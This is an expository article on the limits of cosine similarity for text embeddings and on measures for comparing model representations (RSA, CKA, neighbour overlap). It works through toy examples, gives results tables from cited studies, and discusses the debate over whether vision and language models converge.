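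Suppose two items have the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their cosine is 0.8. If we triple the second coordinate of every item and divide the second coordinate of every user by 3, every dot product between a user and an item stays the same, so the system makes the same recommendations. But the items are now at (3, 3) and (3, −3), and their cosine is 0. With a factor of 9 instead of 3, the cosine would be −0.8.

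The penalty that training puts on large values determines whether this freedom remains. If the penalty applies only to the predictions, the stretch is undetermined. In an extreme case with as many dimensions as items, one of the equally good solutions gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. Penalizing the user vectors and the item vectors separately, which resembles weight decay, makes the cosines unique. Steck and colleagues note that even then nobody knows whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity.

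Their proof covers only linear models. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, because different layers may have different penalties, but they didn't test any.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the proof but argues that the freedom disappears if training keeps every vector at length 1, as it often does for text embedding models. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, because training has already fixed one of the possible stretches.

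This argument works only if the proportions of the parts vary enough between texts. In the four texts, topic always makes up 90% of the squared length, so we could shrink every topic part and enlarge every tone part until each makes up half, without changing any vector's length. But the cosine between the two law texts would fall from 0.8 to 0. In a large and varied collection, such a rescaling would normally change the length of some vectors, so Bouhsine's advice is sound in practice. Following it makes the cosine well defined, but the facets still contribute according to their size.

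### Small facets with large consequences

Negation can have little weight in overall similarity even when it matters greatly to the meaning. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) used the sentence model SONAR to embed a long sentence stating that additional funding "may be available" for certain grants. Changing the phrase to "may not be available" gave a cosine of 0.98 with the original. Changing it to "may very well be available" gave a lower cosine, 0.96, although the meaning is almost the same.

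If negating a text reverses one part of its embedding and leaves the rest unchanged, a cosine of 0.98 between the text and its negation means that the reversed part makes up only 1% of the squared length, but a linear probe might still recover that part perfectly.

This is a single example, but Opitz and Frank (2022), in *SBERT studies Meaning Representations*, found the same weakness in 2,500 pairs of sentences. They tested SBERT, a widely used model trained to give similar sentences a high cosine. Its cosines had almost no correlation (−0.02) with how well the sentences agreed in their use of negation.

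Whether 0.98 is a mistake depends on the purpose. Someone looking for documents about the grants wants both versions, while someone checking whether funding is available needs their embeddings to be far apart. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) makes this choice explicit in one test by setting the target score at −1 for a statement and its negation, 0 for a statement and a version beginning "There is no evidence that", and 1 for a statement and a hedged version. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) uses a simpler check, comparing a sentence with a paraphrase and then with its negation, which anyone can repeat with their own texts.

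### Measuring one facet of an existing embedding

One remedy is to keep the embedding but compare only part of it. We can estimate a tone subspace and compute similarity inside it, or we can delete an unwanted facet and compare what remains. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) takes the second approach. It assumes that a document's embedding is a linear sum of its content and confounding facets such as source or language, and it deletes the known confounders with LEACE before measuring similarity.

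This works on stored embeddings without retraining the model, but the limits of LEACE still apply. For example, if one source's texts are mostly about law, removing information about the source also distorts information about the topic.

One shortcut is to embed the name of an aspect, such as "side effects", and use the result as the aspect's direction. *The Critical Role of Aspects in Measuring Document Similarity* (Hossain, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tests this on about 26,000 combinations of a document pair and an aspect. The documents came from news, politics, medicine, peer reviews and hotel reviews, and GPT-4o had labelled how similar the two documents in each pair were in the given aspect.

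| Method | Correlation with the labels |
|---|---|
| Cosine of the whole documents | 0.21–0.24 |
| Difference along the direction of the aspect's name | 0.14–0.17 |
| Extract the relevant sentences, then embed them (best extraction models) | about 0.58 |

The cosine similarity between whole documents was bound to do poorly, because it gives a pair the same score for every aspect. Comparing documents along the direction of the aspect's name did even worse, probably because that direction measures how much a document is about side effects rather than what it reports about them. Two studies with opposite findings could therefore get the same score. This result is evidence against using the name's direction as a shortcut, but not against subspaces estimated from labelled texts.

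The third method filters the text instead of splitting the embedding. A language model picks out the sentences about the aspect from each document, and the embedding model then compares only those. The choice of embedding model made little difference, but very small extraction models failed almost completely. This approach suits aspects that appear in particular sentences, so it can't isolate tone, which is present in every sentence.

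Naming the aspect also helped human annotators agree. Two of the study's authors judged similarity, and their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.905 with a stated aspect and 0.502 without one. Part of the disagreement between a cosine and a human rating may therefore come from a question that leaves the aspect unstated, rather than from the embedding.

### Building the facets in

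The alternative is to train the model so that chosen parts of its embedding carry specific facets. Opitz and Frank assigned 16 of SBERT's 384 dimensions to each of 15 aspects of meaning and left the remaining 144 for everything else. To get training targets, they used a program that turns a sentence into a graph of its meaning, then scored how well two graphs matched on each aspect, such as negation or quantifiers (words like "two" or "every"). Training pushed the cosine within each 16-dimension block towards the score for that aspect. A second objective kept the overall cosine close to that of the original SBERT.

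| Aspect | Original SBERT, whole embedding | Original SBERT, best coordinates for the aspect | Trained block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Quantifiers | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| Named entities | −0.14 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Semantic roles (who did what to whom) | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Concepts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

(The figures are rank correlations with the scores from the graphs.)

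The overall cosine matched human ratings about as well as before, with a correlation of 0.837 on a standard test, compared with 0.831. Training the model on these aspects alone, without the second objective, lowered the correlation to 0.517, which made the cosine a much worse measure of overall similarity.

The blocks make a score easier to explain, but they don't necessarily correct it. After training, "The man likes cheese" and "the man doesn't like cheese" still had a fairly high overall similarity, and only the negation block, with a similarity of −0.30, showed the difference. Each block also carries information about other aspects, because training rewarded it for matching its own aspect but didn't penalise this overlap. On the standard test, similarity in the negation block correlated at 0.62 with overall similarity.

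In *SemCSE-Multi*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) built a more recent version for scientific abstracts about invasive species. For each abstract, a language model wrote short summaries that each covered one aspect, such as the species or the method. For each aspect, they trained an embedding model that places summaries of the same abstract close together. They then trained one model to predict all of these embeddings from the abstract itself. This model computes a single vector of 768 numbers and predicts each aspect's embedding by applying a different linear map to that vector.

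| Aspect | Best of five general scientific models | Embedding for the aspect |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis (human labels) | 0.229 | 0.420 |
| Methodology | 0.319 | 0.467 |
| Species | 0.375 | 0.448 |
| Ecosystem | 0.315 | 0.373 |
| Research question | 0.378 | 0.400 |
| Recommendation | 0.094 | 0.078 |

(The figures are rank correlations with similarity labels. A language model produced the labels for every aspect except the first.)

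The gains are large for hypotheses and methods but small for research questions, where the hypothesis embedding did better (0.455) than the research-question embedding. The method failed for recommendations, probably because few abstracts contain any and the language model sometimes invented them. The facets also overlap, as one would expect of species and ecosystems. Each map produces 150 numbers, so six maps would need 900 dimensions to be fully separate, more than the vector's 768, unless some use fewer than 150.

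With separate embeddings, users can choose the weights themselves to reflect what they want to compare. Brinner and Zarrieß multiply the distance for each aspect by the user's weight and add up the results, which is again a weighted average of facets.

Finding a facet in a model trained to separate it doesn't show whether the original model represented it. Opitz and Frank's trained block for quantifiers shows that SBERT could learn to separate quantifier information, but the best coordinates of the original SBERT contained almost nothing useful about quantifiers. They tested only single coordinates, so a subspace in other directions might have done better. For a search tool, the distinction matters mainly because a retrained model has to embed every stored text again. Someone who wants to know how an existing model represents tone has to look for it in that model's own embeddings.

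### When one overall score is the right tool

A single score works well when the task needs the same mix of facets that the model learned to compare. The standard case is finding paraphrases or documents on the same subject with a well-spread text embedding model. Splitting the embedding can make broad measures worse. For example, SBERT's whole embedding tracked shared concepts slightly better than the block trained for them.

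Mixing facets also helps when they are evidence for the same answer. *STEB* (2026) compared 40 models on 96 datasets about writing style and found that none was best at everything. Style embeddings that keep some information about meaning did best at identifying authors who tend to write about particular subjects, because the subject then helps identify the author. When the datasets controlled for topic, embeddings trained to exclude content did best.

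An overall similarity score is unsuitable when a small facet is decisive, such as negation in a factual claim, or when we need to know how two texts are alike. Texts like the four about law and sport can show which facets affect the score. If changing the tone barely moves the cosine but changing the topic reverses it, a high score is evidence of a shared topic but almost no evidence of a shared tone.

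## Comparing two models by the similarity of their embeddings

Researchers also want to know whether two models represent the same inputs in the same way. They usually compute the similarities between inputs within each model, then compare those similarities across the two models. They can't take the cosine between one model's embedding of a text and the other's, because the coordinates of the two spaces don't correspond and the spaces may have different numbers of dimensions. If both models place the two law texts close together and the sport texts far from them, their embeddings are similar in that respect, whatever the coordinates.

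The approach comes from neuroscience. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) points out that comparing activity patterns directly would require matching the measurement points in a brain scan to the units of a network, which is difficult and generally takes a separate experiment. Comparing similarities makes this matching unnecessary.

Researchers often treat a high similarity score against brain data or a respected reference model as a sign of quality. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (2014), for example, used a set of 96 pictures and judged vision models by whether pictures with similar embeddings also produced similar responses in a visual area of the brain. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) gives one version of the reasoning: if improving a model moves it towards an ideal representation of reality, and brains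 share that representation, then better models should match brain data more closely.

### Three measures

**Representational similarity analysis** (RSA) builds a table for each model, where the entry D(i, j) is the dissimilarity between the embeddings of inputs i and j, such as their distance or 1 minus their correlation. The score is the correlation between the two tables over all pairs of different inputs, often a rank correlation.

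**Linear centred kernel alignment** (CKA) became popular after *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Let the rows of X and Y be the two models' embeddings of the same inputs, with each model's average subtracted. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖_F² / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F).

The similarity score is the cosine between the two models' tables of dot products, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, with each table treated as a vector. It lies between 0 and 1. Rotating a model's embeddings or scaling them all by the same factor doesn't change the score, but stretching them along one direction does.

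**Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap** is the share of an input's k nearest neighbours that the two models have in common, averaged over inputs.

We can apply all three to the version of the four texts in which topic and tone are at right angles, x = 3s·a + t·b. The table compares this full model with three others. RSA uses distances and a rank correlation, and the neighbour comparison uses k = 1.

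| Second model | CKA | RSA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has lost tone entirely | 0.994 | 0.87 | 100% |
| Keeps only tone | 0.110 | 0 | 0% |
| Keeps both, but stores tone in nine coordinates | 0.781 | 0.87 | 50% |
| Average if we shuffle the texts of either of the first two | 0.368 | 0 | 33% |

The model without tone gets the best scores, although it can't distinguish a formal text from a casual one. The third model contains everything the full model does, but its CKA is lower. Its 50% comes from ties, because each text is equally far from two others. The model that keeps only tone represents tone perfectly, but its CKA is lower than the average for shuffled texts.

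When the facets are uncorrelated and each has its own orthogonal direction, CKA is the cosine between the two models' lists of variances. The full model's list is (9, 1), and the model without tone has (9, 0), so the score is 9/√82, or 0.994. The cosine depends on the squared variances, so large facets count for more than their share of the variance. If tone had only 1% of the variance, a model could lose it and still score 0.99995.

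Low scores are also hard to interpret. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that raw CKA and RSA are sensitive to duplicated features and unequal scaling, so two networks can correspond exactly by the paper's definition without scoring high.

### A facet can be important and have little variance

Trained networks can have equally lopsided variances. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network on lists of 32 bits to answer an easy question, whether a particular bit was 1, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The network learned to answer both perfectly on new inputs, and its output layer computed both answers from the last hidden layer with a linear classifier.

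The easy answer explained over 50% of the variance in that hidden layer, while the hard one explained only about 5%. The first two principal components showed two clean clusters according to the easy answer and almost no trace of the hard one. The variance explained by the easy answer kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard one.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up aimed at neuroscientists, shows how this affects RSA. Networks trained on both questions looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. The hard-only networks didn't look much like each other either. With several questions of each kind, networks trained on hard questions looked less like other networks trained on the same questions than like networks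 trained on easy questions about the same bits.

This is a problem for comparing models with brains. Researchers often use the match between two people's brain data as a ceiling on how well any model could match that data. In the experiment with several questions, the easy-only networks would exceed a ceiling set the same way for the hard-only networks, even though they can't answer any of the hard questions.

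Lampinen and colleagues identify two causes:

- **Learning order.** Networks usually learn simple features first, and features learned first get more variance. Training on the hard question first narrowed the gap, but the easy answer still dominated.
- **Several ways to compute the hard answer.** To check whether exactly one of two bits is 1, a network can compute "at least one, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These routes produce different intermediate results, which no linear map can convert into each other. The variance is therefore spread over more directions, and two networks that take different routes look dissimilar.

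To account for the second cause, the researchers counted the variance explained by every possible pattern of the bits relevant to the hard answer. This alone left a large gap, but when they also trained the hard answer first, the gap disappeared.

Transformers and image networks showed similar biases. Features that were more common in the training data, or that a transformer had to output earlier, also tended to account for more variance. Some combinations of architecture, optimiser and task weakened or even reversed these biases.

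A different measure won't necessarily fix this. One that ignores variance would give noise as much weight as the answers, and all but two dimensions of this network's hidden layer are irrelevant to the output.

### Computing with encrypted numbers

The link between how a representation looks and what a system computes with it can be much weaker still. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces an encrypted result, and decrypting that result gives the same answer as an ordinary calculation.

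A toy code, much too simple to be secure, shows how this is possible. Encode the numbers 0 to 5 as follows:

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Multiplying the codes for two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by 7 gives the code for their sum. For 2 + 3, the codes are 2 and 6. Their product is 12, which leaves a remainder of 5, the code for 5. Sums above 5 wrap around to 0. The addition is systematic, but the codes are out of order, and the distances between them have little relation to the distances between the numbers. Real schemes support any calculation built from additions and multiplications and hide the numbers far better.

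The encryption example proves that a system can use a feature systematically without representing it in a form that a linear probe or a similarity score would detect. Nobody suggests that language models encrypt their embeddings, however. Lampinen and colleagues note that computing on encrypted data is too slow for many uses, and that practical constraints like this may push real systems towards simpler representations.

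### Different directions, same performance

Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, compared three ways of getting a sentence embedding from one model: the average over all tokens, the vector of the special token that such models add at the start of a sentence, and the vector of a random token. They measured the cosines between the three for the same sentences in four models related to BERT. They then trained linear probes on each kind of embedding for 216 linguistic tasks. These are the average scores on the tasks about word forms:

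| Model | Average and special token are | Average | Special token | Random token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Quite dissimilar | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Electra | Nearly orthogonal | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| DeBERTa | Nearly orthogonal | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa | Close | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.52 |

In Electra, nearly orthogonal embeddings perform almost equally well. Nastase and Merlo say the same of DeBERTa, but its gaps of 0.13 here and 0.17 on syntax are hard to call small. In RoBERTa, by contrast, similar embeddings get very different scores. Its special token scored almost exactly 0.333 on many tasks. If the score is the usual macro-averaged F1, a probe that always gives the same answer on a balanced two-class test would also get 0.333, so the probes probably learned nothing on those tasks.

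The random token is better evidence that a high cosine doesn't guarantee similar performance. Its vector is close to the average in all four models, yet it scored 0.15 to 0.22 lower.

Two embeddings could also perform equally well because they store the same information in different places. To test this, Nastase and Merlo used 4,004 sentences with 14 patterns of phrases, such as a singular subject followed by a plural prepositional phrase and a singular verb. A small network had to compress a sentence's embedding to five numbers, then use them to build an embedding closer to that of another sentence with the same pattern than to those of seven sentences with different patterns. They trained the network on one kind of embedding and tested it on the other two. It still worked well for BERT and Electra, so their three kinds of embedding seem to store this information in the same way. For DeBERTa,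 the network did poorly even when tested on the kind of embedding it was trained on, so we can learn little about that model from this test.

The network in this test isn't linear, but a linear example shows how the same information can be decoded from two embeddings with a low cosine. The vectors (10, 0, 1) and (0, 10, 1) have a cosine of 0.01, yet a probe that reads the third coordinate gets 1 from both. That shared coordinate is too small to affect the cosine much, like the negation in the sentence about grants. Nastase and Merlo's earlier work on Electra, *Tracking linguistic information in transformer-based sentence embeddings through targeted sparsification* (2024), found that information about phrases is in specific regions of the special token's vector, which fits this explanation.

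These results are about cosine similarity and don't directly apply to RSA or CKA. If one set of embeddings were a rotated copy of the other, the cosines between them could all be 0 while CKA was 1.

### What a high score does establish

A CKA of exactly 1 means that, on the inputs tested, the two sets of embeddings are identical up to a shift, a rotation and a uniform scaling, so a linear probe can read any facet equally well from either.

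A score below 1 but well above chance shows that the two models arrange the inputs similarly along their largest directions of variation, which is often useful to know. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that CKA could match corresponding layers of networks trained from different random seeds, while several other measures could not. Even the misleading RSA result for networks trained on both questions reflects a real similarity, because those networks share the easy computation with networks trained only on the easy question.

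The score also depends on the inputs. If we compare the four-text models on the two law texts alone, the CKA of the model that keeps only tone rises from 0.110 to 1, because those texts differ only in tone.

### Are models converging?

Similarity scores are the main evidence in a debate about whether AI models are becoming more alike. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. They called this the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. Using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, they found that more capable language models shared more nearest neighbours with vision models.

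Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can score higher by chance. In wider models, embeddings vary in more directions, which raises the CKA that unrelated embeddings would get. Deeper models offer more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report only the best pair. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model many times, repeat the whole procedure each time (including the choice of the best layers), and find the threshold c that only 5% of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is

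(s − c) / (1 − c),

or 0 if the observed score s is below c. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while that of neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry.

The ten nearest of 1,024 pictures are the nearest 1%, so a picture's neighbours may share only a broad category with it, such as buildings. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched for neighbours among up to 15 million pictures. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of models of the same kind kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62. When the researchers kept the neighbourhood at 1% of the collection, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable.

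Koepke and colleagues also compared models on ImageNet photographs with long descriptions. CKA between vision and language models was 83–92% of that between two vision models, but for RSA the figure was only 51–58%. Three main directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA. RSA between vision and language was 0.75 with those three alone and fell to 0.55 as the rest were added. Adding directions kept improving each model's match with its own full representation, so they weren't just noise. The two kinds of model therefore seem to represent broad categories similarly but organise the details differently.

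In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that convergence isn't only local. They connected all the inputs in each model with the shortest possible network of links (a minimum spanning tree) and found that more capable models shared more links, even after calibration. The agreement weakened when they also required the links to have similar lengths. However, such a tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that these links made up about 88% of the shared ones, so comparing trees mostly repeats neighbour overlap with k = 1.

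Shi and colleagues also question whether Gröger and colleagues have ruled out global convergence. For CKA, the threshold c depends on the highest chance score among the pairs of layers, and that score can rise faster with model size than the real score does. In the LLaMA-1 models, calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of the best pair, using the original preprocessing, the trend kept its direction in all four families of language models. But preprocessing alone can reverse the trend, as in the BLOOMZ models, where a simpler normalisation changed the correlation at the middle layers from 0.70 to −1.00. Two of the families have only three sizes each, too few to establish a trend. It is still unclear whether the overall geometry converges.

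Shuffling doesn't correct for similarity that exists before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. Untrained networks of similar design process the same text in similar ways. This similarity depends on the correct pairing of inputs, so shuffling removes it from the baseline but not from the score. Comparisons between language models therefore need untrained networks as a second baseline.

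*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the more basic objection that similar internal structures aren't enough to show that two models represent the same things. In the toy code, for example, the same six codes could equally stand for six months.

The best-supported conclusion is that vision and language models share a coarse arrangement of their inputs. Lampinen and colleagues suggest this may be because models mainly converge on the easiest features, which dominate every model's variance. They also consider a more optimistic explanation, that learning systems find similar solutions because they face the same constraints. Similarity scores alone can't show which explanation is correct.

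### What to report instead of one score

A usable comparison includes the inputs, layers, preprocessing and similarity measure, since changing any of these can change the result. It gives the raw score alongside the scores obtained with shuffled inputs and with untrained networks. It also needs a realistic upper limit, such as the score between two good models of the same kind. A comparison by neighbour overlap should cover several neighbourhood sizes, each expressed as a share of the collection.

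The comparison should then look at facets separately. One way is to hold the dominant facet fixed, as Koepke and colleagues did when they computed RSA within each category of photograph. Another is to measure how well a probe can read each facet from each model, and to test whether changing the embeddings within the facet's subspace changes both models' outputs in the same way. These tests cover only the facets someone thought to include, so it also helps to compare the models' behaviour on a wide range of inputs, since a difference can reveal a facet that the similarity score missed.

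For the full four-text model and the one that has lost tone, the report could look like this:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| CKA on all four texts | 0.994 (0.368 on average after shuffling) |
| CKA on the two law texts only | Undefined, because the second model gives both texts the same embedding |
| Accuracy of a topic probe | 100% in both models |
| Accuracy of a tone probe | 100% in the full model, 50% in the other |
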